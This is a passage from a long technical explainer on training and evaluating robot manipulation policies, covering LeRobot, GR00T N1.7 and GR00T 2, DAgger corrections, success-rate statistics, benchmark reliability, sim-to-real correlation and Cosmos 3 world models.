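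The flaw matters especially to people who still use GR00T N1.5, because they have to stay on version 0.5.1. The sample server in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* guide accepts connections only from its own computer, but the risk grows when a user opens the server to a network so that a robot elsewhere can connect. Until Hugging Face confirms the fix, users should keep the server on a trusted private network.

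LeRobot saves trained weights in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and descriptions of them but no runnable code. Loading a shared model's weights therefore avoids the risk of pickle files, which can run code when loaded, though any program that comes with the model could still be harmful.

### Learning from corrections

Even a policy that runs smoothly can drift away from the situations in its demonstrations, and longer tasks suffer much more from this.

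As a simplified example, suppose a policy has a small probability ε of going off course at each step and never recovers. Over *T* steps, the average number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2$$

when ε*T* is small. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the apple task's 600 steps, this comes to about 18. If the task is twice as long, the number rises almost fourfold, to about 70. But if the policy can recover within *k* steps, the average is no more than about ε*Tk*. With *k* = 20, that is 1.2 steps, or 2.4 for the longer task.

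Adding successful demonstrations may make mistakes rarer, but those demonstrations show little about how to recover. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the policy run and recording what an expert would do in the situations it reaches. The idea comes from a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, according to Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* guide. In the original method, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy reaches. This is impractical for a person operating a robot arm, so in a 2019 version, HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over only when necessary.

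`lerobot-rollout` includes a DAgger mode based on this approach:

1. The policy controls the robot while a person watches.
2. When a failure looks likely, the person presses a key or foot pedal. The robot holds its position, and motors in the leader arm move it to match the robot's pose.
3. The person takes control, brings the robot back to a familiar position and completes the part of the task that was going wrong.
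4. The person hands control back, and the policy continues from there.

If the leader arm didn't match the robot's pose first, the robot would jump when the person took over. The example scripts in Hugging Face's guide therefore work only with leader arms whose motors the software can control, such as the SO-101's.

By default, `lerobot-rollout` saves only the corrections, each as a separate episode. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* documentation also describes a mode that records everything and marks which frames came from the person. The policy's own frames include its mistakes just before each takeover. Ordinary behaviour cloning would copy those mistakes, so users may want to remove those frames before training.

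The user then merges the corrections with the original demonstrations and fine-tunes the policy on both. The original data helps the policy keep the skills it already had. In Hugging Face's example, π0 trains for 50,000 steps on demonstrations, a person records 50 episodes with corrections, and the model trains for another 20,000 steps. The user can repeat the cycle to address the mistakes each new version makes.

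Hugging Face cites research in which corrections improved large policies, but gives no measurements for LeRobot's own tool. The method also requires someone to watch the robot closely enough to step in before it fails.

Equipment is another limit. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* that some existing systems allow fine corrections but, like leader arms, work only with particular arm designs.

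Stopping the robot can also disturb tasks that depend on steady contact, such as wiping a surface or pushing in a plug. LeRobot's DAgger mode pauses the policy and gives the person full control. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the person nudge the robot while the policy keeps running, then learns small adjustments to the policy's actions.

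## How well do the trained policies perform?

In independent tests on real robots, fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.7 completed 28 per cent of attempts at one set of tasks and 51 per cent at another. N1.7 outperforms N1.6, but it beats π0.5, a rival VLA from Physical Intelligence, in some tests and not others. Scores in simulation can be much higher, partly because developers often test a policy in scenes very similar to the ones it trained on.

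### Measuring a success rate

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. A simulator tracks every object's position, so it can automatically check a condition such as whether the apple is on the plate. On a real robot, a person usually has to watch and judge. NVIDIA's model card for N1.7 describes both methods, with human observers scoring real tasks such as packing groceries.

Real tests are also hard to repeat, because a small change in lighting or starting position can change the result. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote testing service that uses the same hardware, lighting, table layout and reset procedure for every policy. It offers 18 real tasks, on three kinds of robot, and 42 simulated tasks.

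Measured performance also depends on how success is defined. *RoboInF* (2026) tested N1.7 and another model in 861 simulated episodes per condition and found that a policy can count as successful at a task even when it breaks requirements about how to do it. A robot told to lift a cup by its handle, for example, might grasp the rim and still put the cup in the right place.

Developers sometimes report prediction error instead of success rate. They measure it in an open-loop test, which compares the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the robot, so its mistakes affect its later inputs. The model card *gr00t n1.7 so101 molmoact2* reports prediction error on samples from 112 episodes kept out of training, and warns that this is not a success rate.

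The two new reward models in LeRobot 0.6.0 can do some of the judging. Robometer, which has 4 billion parameters, learned by comparing examples from over a million robot trajectories, and it scores both progress and success. TOPReward needs no special training. It gives an ordinary vision-language model the instruction and a video of the robot, then reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Hugging Face gives no error rate for either in its release notes, so users should compare a sample of the scores with their own judgement.

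### How many attempts are enough?

NVIDIA's apple-moving walkthrough ends by printing a success rate of 100 per cent, based on one episode. A policy that succeeds only 2.5 per cent of the time would produce the same printout once in 40 tries, on average. The table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each of three results, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Successes | Printed rate | 95% range |
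|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | about 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | about 88% to 92% |

The first range is exact, and the others use Wilson's approximation, which works well for larger samples. NVIDIA recommends 100 complete episodes for a representative result, or 1,000 for a stronger estimate. Running ten times as many episodes narrows the range to about a third of its width.

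These ranges describe one trained policy. Training the same model again on the same data may give a different result, because the training software alters the images at random. In its instructions for N1.7, NVIDIA warns that results can vary by 5 to 6 per cent between training runs, so running 1,000 episodes of one policy can't establish that a 2 per cent gain came from a better model.

### What Isaac Lab-Arena and LeRobot standardise

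Isaac Lab-Arena keeps the simulated task separate from the policy, so it can test different policies on the same task with the same success criterion. For the apple task, it reports how often the robot succeeded and how often the apple moved, which helps distinguish a robot that dropped the apple from one that never reached it.

LeRobot's `lerobot-eval` command runs nine families of benchmarks, including Isaac Lab-Arena, an older set called Meta-World and these seven:

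| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 130 tasks in five suites, including spatial relations, different objects and changing goals |
| LIBERO-plus | About 10,000 altered versions of LIBERO tasks, with changes to lighting, camera viewpoint, wording and more |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 two-armed tasks with randomised scenes |
| RoboCasa365 | 365 kitchen tasks in 2,500 generated kitchens |
| RoboCerebra | Long tasks made up of three to six sub-goals |
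| RoboMME | 16 memory tasks, such as counting repetitions or tracking hidden objects |
| VLABench | Knowledge and reasoning, from physics questions to making coffee |

Hugging Face supplies a SmolVLA baseline for each of the six benchmarks added in July, but its release notes give no scores for GR00T N1.7.

A shared command makes tests easier to repeat, but users still have to choose matching settings. Hugging Face's *LIBERO* guide recommends running ten episodes of each of 40 tasks and averaging the results over three random seeds. When two policies are compared, both should start from the same object positions. Users also have to specify in the simulator whether the policy outputs relative or absolute actions, and they should report the exact version of the training data.

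A mistake in the set-up can ruin a result. In *Technical Report* (2026), a study of one-step action generation for GR00T N1.7, π0.5 scored 0.0 per cent on all four standard LIBERO suites. The researchers left this score out of their main comparison because a fault in the test or in the handling of actions was the more likely explanation. Hugging Face measured 97.5 per cent for its own fine-tuned π0.5 on the same suites.

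### GR00T N1.7 against N1.6

NVIDIA reports that N1.7 improved on N1.6 by 10 per cent on DROID-F0, 61 per cent on DROID-F6, 5 per cent on SimplerEnv Bridge and 2 per cent on SimplerEnv Fractal. DROID is a collection of recordings from real Franka arms. SimplerEnv simulates two real set-ups, a WidowX arm for Bridge and a Google robot for Fractal.

NVIDIA announced these gains without giving the underlying scores, explaining what F0 and F6 mean, or specifying whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. The difference between the two measures matters most for DROID-F6. A rise of 61 percentage points is possible only if N1.6 scored 39 per cent or less, whereas a relative gain of 61 per cent could be a rise from 20 to about 32 per cent.

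NVIDIA's published scores for N1.6 on four Fractal tasks average about 76 per cent, so a 2 per cent gain on those tasks would bring N1.7 to about 78 per cent, whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

In its instructions for the April early-access release, NVIDIA calls N1.7's performance "comparable" to N1.6's, with better generalisation and language-following. The Bridge and Fractal gains are consistent with comparable performance, since both are within the variation NVIDIA expects between training runs. The DROID-F6 gain is much larger and may reflect the better generalisation, but without a definition of the test this is a guess. NVIDIA's April release post has no scores that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

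A newer base model also doesn't guarantee a better policy. One user fine-tuned N1.7 to open a cabinet in RoboCasa, using 500 human demonstrations and 8,644 generated ones. The result, *GR00T-N1.7 · RoboCasa OpenCabinet (MimicGen two-stage)*, succeeded 53 per cent of the time, against about 70 per cent for an N1.5 model trained on many tasks. The two models were trained too differently for this to be a fair comparison of the versions. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) cites a published average of 43.0 per cent for N1.5 across short RoboCasa tasks included in that model's training.

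### Does LeRobot's version match NVIDIA's?

In Hugging Face's parity test, its version of N1.7 gave the same outputs as NVIDIA's for the same inputs. A test of the complete model has to give both versions the same random noise at the start of each action chunk. Matching outputs don't show that fine-tuning in LeRobot produces equally good policies.

The older LIBERO comparison for N1.5 did use fine-tuned policies, and the two versions' averages were about a percentage point apart. Hugging Face's *GR00T N1.5 Policy* documentation says LeRobot's version trained for 30,000 steps, but doesn't give the number of test episodes. If each of the three suites was tested with 100 episodes, as Hugging Face now recommends, chance alone could easily shift the gap between the averages by up to 5 percentage points, so the two versions could still differ modestly in performance.

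NVIDIA offers a version of N1.7 fine-tuned on LIBERO, but its main instructions don't give that version's success rates.

### What a high LIBERO score shows

N1.6 does very well on LIBERO, but this says little about how it copes elsewhere. The ETH Robotics Club in Zurich tested a community version of N1.6 fine-tuned on LIBERO, in *GR00T N1.6: LIBERO Is Not a Reliable Benchmark*. The club ran the same policy with and without the written instruction:

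| LIBERO suite | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% (100 of 100) | 63% (32 of 51) |
| Object | 97% (97 of 100) | 46% (23 of 50) |
| Goal | 98% (98 of 100) | 14% (7 of 50) |

The club concludes that the policy memorised the training scenes. The Spatial result supports this, because the policy could often work out the task from the scene alone. The Goal result is weaker evidence of memorisation. The target in that suite changes from task to task, so a policy that relies on its instructions should do badly without them.

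The club then tested the policy in RoboCasa, a different simulated environment, with the same make of arm. The policy failed all 54 attempts. The result shows that a near-perfect LIBERO score doesn't carry over to another simulator, though a policy might be expected to struggle without further training for the new cameras and scenes.

*RoboLab* (2026) attributes inflated scores on existing benchmarks to overlap between training and test scenes, and introduces 120 new tasks to address this. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, N1.6 succeeded in 87 of 1,200 attempts, or 7.2 per cent, and ranks 19th of 21 entries. It failed all 170 attempts at the most complex tasks. π0.5 scored 28.0 per cent and the leading system 86.0 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't include N1.7.

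#### Changed wording

The ETH club also reran NVIDIA's own fine-tuned N1.6 on SimplerEnv Fractal, in *GR00T N1.6: Zero-Shot vs Fine-Tuned on Google Robot Tasks*.

| Task | NVIDIA, 200 episodes | ETH club, 10 or 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 97.5% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 87.5% | 40% |
| Open a drawer | 44.0% | 0% |
| Move one object near another | 75.5% | 100% |

The club's samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drawer results. A policy with a true success rate of 44 per cent would fail ten times in a row only about three times in 1,000. Some difference in the set-up probably lowered the scores.

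In the Coke can task, the policy failed all ten attempts when it got no instruction, so the wording had some influence. But when the club told it *not* to pick up the can, the policy still picked it up in seven of ten attempts, and the other three looked like ordinary failures. The club also asked the robot to move its gripper to each corner of the workspace, but it reliably reached only the bottom right, the one position that appeared in its training data.

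### Tests on real robots

Two studies give success rates for N1.7 and π0.5 on real robots after fine-tuning both on the same demonstrations.

| Study | Attempts per model | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-X, seven tasks | 140 | 50.7% | 36.4% |
| ε̃, ten tasks | 50 | 28% | 40% |

The seven-task results come from *LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing VLA. The researchers used four robots and collected 500 to 1,200 demonstrations per task. N1.7 succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts to pick up and place a roll of tape and 60 per cent of attempts to fold cloth. Its success rate was only 35 per cent for inserting a battery, and 20 per cent each for fitting a small part into a slot and arranging tableware.

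The team's own model, LM-X, averaged 73.5 per cent. It uses the same VLM as N1.7 but has about twice as many parameters in total, and the team chose one of its settings separately for each task. The results table gives LM-X 80 per cent on the part-fitting task, but the gain listed beside it and an average later in the text both imply 60. A score of 60 would lower LM-X's overall average to about 71 per cent and leave N1.7's unchanged.

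The team also tested N1.7 in simulation on all 50 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. It averaged 55.4 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent for LM-X. N1.7's scores ranged from 100 per cent for pressing an alarm clock to 22 per cent for stamping a seal.

*ε̃* (2026) used only 50 demonstrations per task, which may help explain N1.7's lower score there. It tested whether the random noise at the start of each action chunk biases the robot's movements in a particular direction. With the researchers' two corrections, N1.7's success rate rose from 28 to 60 per cent and π0.5's from 40 to 68 per cent. Developers can therefore fix some of the original failures without a larger model or more demonstrations. Before the corrections, N1.7 had 14 successes and π0.5 had 20, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Lou and colleagues' gap in the other direction, 71 successes against 51, is harder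 to attribute to chance, but their result applies only to the tasks and robots they tested.

#### Changed lighting, positions and objects

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) provides the most useful comparison of N1.6 and N1.7. It tested both versions alongside π0, its variant π0-FAST, and π0.5 on nine tabletop tasks with a real Franka arm. It changed one aspect of the situation at a time, then repeated the comparison in three simulators, including SIMPLER.

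| What changed | Real robot, best first | SIMPLER, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, blur or contrast | N1.7, π0.5, π0, N1.6, π0-FAST | N1.7, N1.6, π0.5, π0, π0-FAST |
| Object positions | π0.5, π0, N1.7, π0-FAST, N1.6 | N1.7, π0.5, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST |
| Wording | π0.5, π0, π0-FAST, N1.7, N1.6 | π0.5, N1.7, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST |
| Unfamiliar objects | π0.5, N1.7, π0, N1.6, π0-FAST | Not tested |

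N1.7 ranked above N1.6 in all four real tests and every simulated one. These results are better evidence of improvement than NVIDIA's unexplained percentages. However, N1.7 ranked only fourth of five when the wording changed, so its better language-following didn't put it ahead of its competitors.

Each real-world ranking is based on about 45 attempts per model, so models ranked next to each other could easily swap places if the tests were repeated. The set-up may also have put GR00T at a disadvantage. The team fine-tuned it to output absolute joint positions because the recordings didn't match its usual format for this arm. N1.7 therefore couldn't use the relative gripper movements that NVIDIA considers important to its performance.

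The researchers also scored how much each change hurt the policies, from 0 for the change that hurt a given policy least to 1 for the one that hurt it most. Averaged across the five models on the real robot, the scores were 0.01 for lighting and image quality, 0.24 for wording, 0.68 for object positions and 1.00 for unfamiliar objects. A user checking whether a policy will work at home should therefore test it with new objects in new places, and worry less about lighting. The visual changes the researchers describe don't include moving the camera, so this advice may not extend to a different viewpoint.

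### How well simulation predicts real performance

Gains in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. N1.6 ranked second or third in SIMPLER but fourth or last on the real arm. SIMPLER also overrated N1.7 when the objects moved or the wording changed. These tasks differed from the Bridge and Fractal tasks NVIDIA used, but the results are still a reason for caution about NVIDIA's SimplerEnv gains.

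Researchers measure agreement between simulated and real results with statistics such as Spearman and Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation compares how the policies rank by success rate in simulation and in reality, with 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired success rates follow a straight line. Neither requires the success rates to be equal, so a simulator that gave every policy half its real success rate would score 1 on both.

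A third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), gives more weight to mistakes between policies whose real performance differs greatly. *PolaRiS* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from scans of real ones, uses it alongside Pearson correlation. Let *R*ᵢ be policy *i*'s real success rate. For each policy, the calculation finds the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages those gaps over all *N* policies:

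$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j\,\text{misranked with}\,i} |R_i - R_j|$$

A policy that the simulator ranks correctly against all the others contributes 0 to the MMRV. If a simulator reverses two policies with real success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the MMRV is 0.10. If their real rates are 60 and 20 per cent, it is 0.40, because someone who trusted the simulator would choose a much worse policy.

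*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports these averages:

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

REALM runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, so its results are encouraging for NVIDIA's simulation tools, but the study didn't test Isaac Lab-Arena. The researchers attribute much of the difference between simulators to realism. REALM was also the only simulator that matched the real robot's results when lighting, object positions and unfamiliar objects were ranked by how much they hurt performance. With only five policies, though, swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking changes the Spearman correlation by 0.1, so small differences in correlation between simulators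 mean little.

Fine-tuning the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement between the simulator and the real robot. With 20, the simulator became worse at showing which changes would cause trouble, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

Other teams report closer agreement. NVIDIA states that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, a benchmark run on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the usual physics simulator with a neural network that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show, then uses a vision-language model to score the video. Across eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's. Testing all eight took 100 hours of computing on an H100 GPU.

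These results suggest that a good simulator can sort strong policies from weak ones. Predicting how often a robot will succeed in a particular kitchen is harder and still requires trials on the robot.

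## What can world models such as Cosmos 3 add?

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to a robot's actions. Developers can use one to make training data, test a policy in predicted scenes, or help a policy choose its actions. The best results so far come from policies that learned to predict video during training. There is less evidence that a robot benefits from predicting the future while it acts, or that generated video makes good training data.

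### What the predictions are for

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can do all three jobs. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the paper that introduces it, explains how the model can learn several skills from one recording of a robot. The training software adds noise to part of the recording, and the model learns to restore what the noise hid. If the noise covers the video, the model learns to predict what the actions would do. If it covers the actions, the model learns to infer which actions produced the video. If it covers both, the model learns to generate a movement and its result.

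| Mode | Given | Predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | An image and a series of actions | Video | Testing a policy |
| Inverse dynamics | Video | Actions | Adding action labels to video |
| Policy | An image and an instruction | Actions and video | Controlling a robot |

Generated video lacks the robot commands needed for ordinary behaviour cloning, but inverse dynamics can estimate them. A developer might start with a photo of a robot arm beside a cup, generate a video of the arm lifting the cup, and estimate the commands that would produce that movement. NVIDIA trained the first GR00T partly on generated robot video and later developed DreamGen, a method for making such data. According to *R²D²*, NVIDIA's overview of its robotics research, DreamGen's data let the company develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours instead of spending months collecting data manually. The 36-hour figure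 doesn't show how much the generated data improved the policy.

A more cautious method changes only the look of an existing recording. In transfer mode, Cosmos 3 generates a colour video that matches a control video, such as a depth map, and a written description. A developer could turn one simulated apple demonstration into several, with a wooden table in one and dim lighting in another. If the arm follows the same path in each version, the original commands still apply.

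A world model can be used to test a policy. The policy receives an image and proposes an action chunk, the world model generates video of the result, and the last frame becomes the policy's next image. This requires no robot or hand-built simulated scene, and *RoboWorld* found that this kind of test can rank policies much as real trials do. However, an error in one predicted frame can carry over into the frames and actions that follow.

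Cosmos 3 generates at most 300 frames at a time, or 12.5 seconds at 24 frames a second, which is just long enough for NVIDIA's apple task. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced more models in the family on 5 November.

### How Cosmos 3 works

Cosmos 3 can take in and produce text, images, video and actions. The two larger versions can also generate sound to go with a video. NVIDIA released those two with the paper in June 2026 and later added the smallest, Edge. The hardware listed in the table is from NVIDIA's guide to the Cosmos software. The memory figures cover only the weights, at two bytes per parameter.

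| Version | Parameters | Memory for weights | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 4 billion | 8 GB | Jetson AGX Orin or Thor, RTX Pro 6000 |
| Nano | 16 billion | 32 GB | RTX Pro 6000, H100 or B200 |
| Super | 64 billion | 128 GB | H200, B200 or GB200 |

Even Nano is too large for an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, unless the user stores its weights at lower precision.

The model has two parts, which NVIDIA calls the reasoner and the generator. The reasoner interprets text and images and writes answers one token at a time, like an ordinary vision-language model. The generator produces images, video, sound and actions by removing noise in steps. It learns this through flow matching, the method GR00T N1.7 uses for actions.

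Each layer has separate weights for the reasoner and the generator, which is why Nano has 16 billion parameters even though it was built from Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model. The two parts interact in the attention step, where the generator can use information from the reasoner, such as which cup the instruction refers to. The reasoner receives no information from the generator, so noisy, half-finished video can't affect how the model interprets the instruction.

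#### A common format for actions

Like GR00T N1.7, Cosmos 3 describes movements relative to an earlier pose. It uses three numbers for a change in position and six for a change in orientation. A single arm takes ten numbers, including one for the gripper's opening, and a pair of arms takes 20. A recording of a person takes 57: nine for the head, nine for each wrist, and three for the position of each of ten fingertips. As in N1.7, small networks for each embodiment convert these lists of numbers to a standard length.

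Video and actions also arrive at different rates, so the model has to know which command goes with which moment in the video. Cosmos 3 places both on one timeline. If a stream has *r* steps per second, each step advances the timeline by

$$\delta = \frac{6}{r}$$

The model compresses every four frames of video into one step, so 24 frames a second become six steps, each of which advances the video stream by δ = 1. For a robot that takes 30 commands a second, each command advances the command stream by δ = 0.2. Both streams therefore advance by 6 each second, and the command that closes the gripper lines up with the frames that show the gripper closing.

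#### Training data and results

NVIDIA trained the reasoner on about 24.2 million examples, most of them images with text. The final 2.2 million concentrate on robots, driving and similar subjects, and half of them are videos. NVIDIA removed near-duplicates and used another AI model to judge the quality of the labels. It trained the generator first on large collections of images, video and sound, and added actions and synthetic scenes in later stages.

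NVIDIA post-trained Nano on DROID's Franka recordings to make a robot policy. The policy scored 39.7 in the paper's results overview, against 28.1 for π0.5. The overview gives no unit, but π0.5 has a 28.0 per cent success rate on the RoboLab leaderboard, so these are probably RoboLab success rates. NVIDIA also reports that the model ranked first on RoboArena's real-robot tests at the time of writing.

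These are good results, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from predicting video. Nano has more than four times as many parameters as π0, the model that preceded π0.5, and the two policies also differ in their earlier training.

### What reached LeRobot

In July, NVIDIA said that Cosmos 3 would help LeRobot users generate and augment data, simulate scenarios and develop policies. LeRobot 0.7.0, which added Cosmos 3 in November, groups it with the policies VLA-JEPA, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. This suggests that the release included it as a model for controlling robots.

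Developers who want Cosmos 3 for the other two purposes can use separate software. NVIDIA's guide explains how to generate video with Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, and how to run the transfer and action modes with a server program called vLLM-Omni. NVIDIA's ready-made container for video generation is simpler to install but lacks both modes.

NVIDIA's guide covers single-arm set-ups such as DROID's Franka and Bridge's WidowX, but not the SO-101. The SO-101's recordings also store joint angles, whereas Cosmos 3 learned from gripper movements. To match that format, a developer would have to calculate the gripper's poses from the recorded angles before post-training.

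### VLA-JEPA, FastWAM and LingBot-VA

The three world-model policies that LeRobot added in July differ mainly in how much predicting they do once training is over.

| Policy | What it predicts in training | What it predicts while acting |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA | Features of future frames, and actions | Actions |
| FastWAM | Future video, and actions | Actions |
| LingBot-VA | Future video, and actions | Future video, and actions |

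VLA-JEPA predicts features, the lists of numbers that a network uses to summarise an image, instead of generating pictures. Features can leave out details such as the grain of a table while keeping the position of a cup. During training, a world model attached to the policy has to predict the features of coming frames from the policy's own actions, which requires the policy to represent what its actions will do. The developers remove the world model after training, so it doesn't slow the finished policy. VLA-JEPA uses a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and one of the three versions on the Hub has already been trained on DROID.

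FastWAM learns to generate the video itself. It combines a video model of about 5 billion parameters with a smaller network for actions. When the robot is running, it skips video generation and removes noise only from the action chunk.

LingBot-VA makes predictions throughout a task. It generates a short stretch of video together with the matching actions, the robot carries out the actions, and the policy takes in the recorded camera images before it predicts the next stretch. Because these images replace the predicted ones, an error in the video can't build up over the whole task.

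Users can also save LingBot-VA's predictions and compare them with the robot's camera footage. If the robot misses a cube but the predicted video shows a clean grasp, the policy probably chose the right object and misjudged the movement or the contact. If the video shows the arm reaching for a different object, the policy went wrong earlier, in choosing the object. According to Hugging Face, LingBot-VA needs a graphics processor with 24 to 32 GB of memory, about two to three times as much as MolmoAct2, a VLA added in the same release.

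### Is it worth predicting while acting?

Predicting video takes much more computation than predicting actions because video requires many more tokens (the units of data that the network processes). Cosmos 3 divides each frame into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, so a frame of 832 by 480 pixels has 26 × 15 = 390 blocks. Each group of four frames takes one token per block. One second of video at 24 frames a second therefore takes 6 × 390 = 2,340 tokens, while the robot's 30 commands for the same second take 30 tokens.

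The generator processes all of these tokens every time it removes some of the noise. NVIDIA's example for a high-resolution video uses 35 such passes, while GR00T N1.7 uses four for an action chunk. Lowering the resolution greatly reduces the number of tokens. At 320 by 192 pixels, a second of video takes 360 tokens, though a thin cable or a small gear may be hard to make out.

It is harder to say whether the extra work raises success rates. Comparing LingBot-VA with FastWAM wouldn't settle it, because a difference could come from the video model or the training data. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with world action models in general, which predict both video and actions. They built a common framework in which a model can generate the video first, the actions first, both together, or each separately, so researchers can change the order without changing anything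 else.

Their most striking result, however, came from training a general video model further on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, adapting it to predict each moment only from earlier ones. Success on LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of longer tasks, rose from 68.4 to 97.8 per cent. Both versions generated video before choosing actions, so the gain came from the extra training. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done without generating video. LIBERO scores can also reflect memorised scenes, although that wouldn't easily explain such a large gain between two versions of one model.

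This evidence supports training on video prediction more strongly than predicting video at run time. A user who wants the benefit without the delay could start with VLA-JEPA or FastWAM. LingBot-VA makes more sense for someone who has a large graphics processor and wants to see what the policy predicted.

### GR00T 2

NVIDIA has adopted the same approach for its own robot models. On 9 November 2026, it introduced GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos. A single diffusion transformer predicts future images and robot actions together. When the robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts both the arm's path and what happens when the part touches the slot.

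This design lets GR00T 2 learn from far more human video than N1.7 did, since a recording can teach the model how scenes change even if it contains no robot commands. Yi Yuqin (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives NVIDIA's figures for the training data:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric human video | about 403,000 | 92% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |
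| Handheld grippers | 10,000 | 2% |

There is about 19 times as much human video as NVIDIA reported for N1.7, and the company has published 100,000 hours of it. In a controlled comparison, adding human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 per cent.

#### Five demonstrations per task

NVIDIA reports that on 50 tasks the test robot had not done before, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts without any demonstrations of the task. The success rate rose to 71 per cent after fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, and to 95 per cent with five. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one RTX 5090.

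Docca describes the result without demonstrations differently, saying that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. That is a much easier standard to meet, because a policy with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Five demonstrations can be enough because pretraining has already covered how objects move and how hands approach them, so the demonstrations mostly have to show what the task requires. But these results involved new tasks on a familiar kind of robot. Yi notes that adapting the model to a robot's body still requires some general movement data. Someone using an arm unfamiliar to the model should therefore expect to record more than five demonstrations for similar results.

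The same condition applies to X-Adapt, NVIDIA's name for learning a task from people or from other robots. A robot that had seen only human demonstrations of the task lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65 per cent of attempts. A YAM arm trained on demonstrations from handheld grippers assembled a toy truck in 60 per cent of attempts. Docca says that such transfer works "without robot demonstrations", which is true of the task itself but leaves out the general data.

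#### Planning and speed

For longer jobs, NVIDIA uses a separate reasoning model to direct GR00T 2. The reasoning model plans the steps, checks progress and intervenes if something goes wrong, such as a dropped part. Robots tried to assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. They succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy with the reasoning model, compared with 71 to 84 times with GR00T 2 alone.

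The division of labour makes sense because general reasoning models are slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks in an NVIDIA study, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. A smaller version of NVIDIA's model, GR00T 2 Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1. GR00T N1.7 took 126 milliseconds on similar hardware before optimisation and about 40 afterwards. A model trained jointly on video and actions can therefore run fast enough for real-time control, though Yi doesn't say whether Turbo generates video while the robot is moving.

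GR00T 2 also ranks among the top three models on four benchmarks, including RoboLab, where GR00T N1.6 came 19th. All of these results come from NVIDIA, and none covers long-term use in a factory. Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing and Siemens is evaluating it, so evidence from factories may follow.

GR00T 2 came too late for LeRobot 0.7.0. NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and code in December. Its 1 December press release lists GR00T 2 among its open models, but the summary there gives no date for adding it to LeRobot.

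### Generated video that breaks physical laws

A video model learns what scenes usually look like, but it is not constrained to obey physics. In a generated video, a cup might pass through a gripper's fingers or rise before they have closed. A policy trained on such a video could learn a grasp that would fail on a real robot.

The effect of such an error depends on how the model is used. If the error is in training data, the policy trains on a wrong example repeatedly. In testing, it can make a failed grasp look successful. A policy such as LingBot-VA receives new camera images after each chunk, which limits the error's effect. VLA-JEPA and FastWAM generate no video when acting.

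Developers can use Cosmos 3's reasoner to filter out some of the bad generated clips automatically, because it can label a video as physically plausible or not. The model's built-in safety filter doesn't check plausibility, since it only screens prompts and blurs faces.

Even a fairly accurate filter misses some bad clips. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips break physical laws, and a filter catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the good ones. The remaining set has 720 good clips and 40 bad ones, which cuts the bad share from 20 to about 5 per cent. Small errors at the moment of contact are the most likely to get past a filter, and they matter most for a robot. A filter from the same family as the generator may miss the same errors that the generator makes.

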